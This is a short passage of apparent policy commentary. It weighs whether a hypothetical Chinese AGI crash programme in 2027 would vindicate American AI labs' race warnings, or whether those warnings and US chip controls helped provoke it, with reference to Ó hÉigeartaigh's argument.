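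The possibility also affects how we should judge the companies later. If Beijing launches a crash programme for AGI in 2027, the labs will probably say they were right all along, and it will be hard to tell whether they predicted it or helped cause it. Evidence that Chinese leaders made the decision before the American warnings and chip controls would support the labs. If Chinese leaders gave those warnings and controls as the reason in their own papers, that would support Ó hÉigeartaigh.
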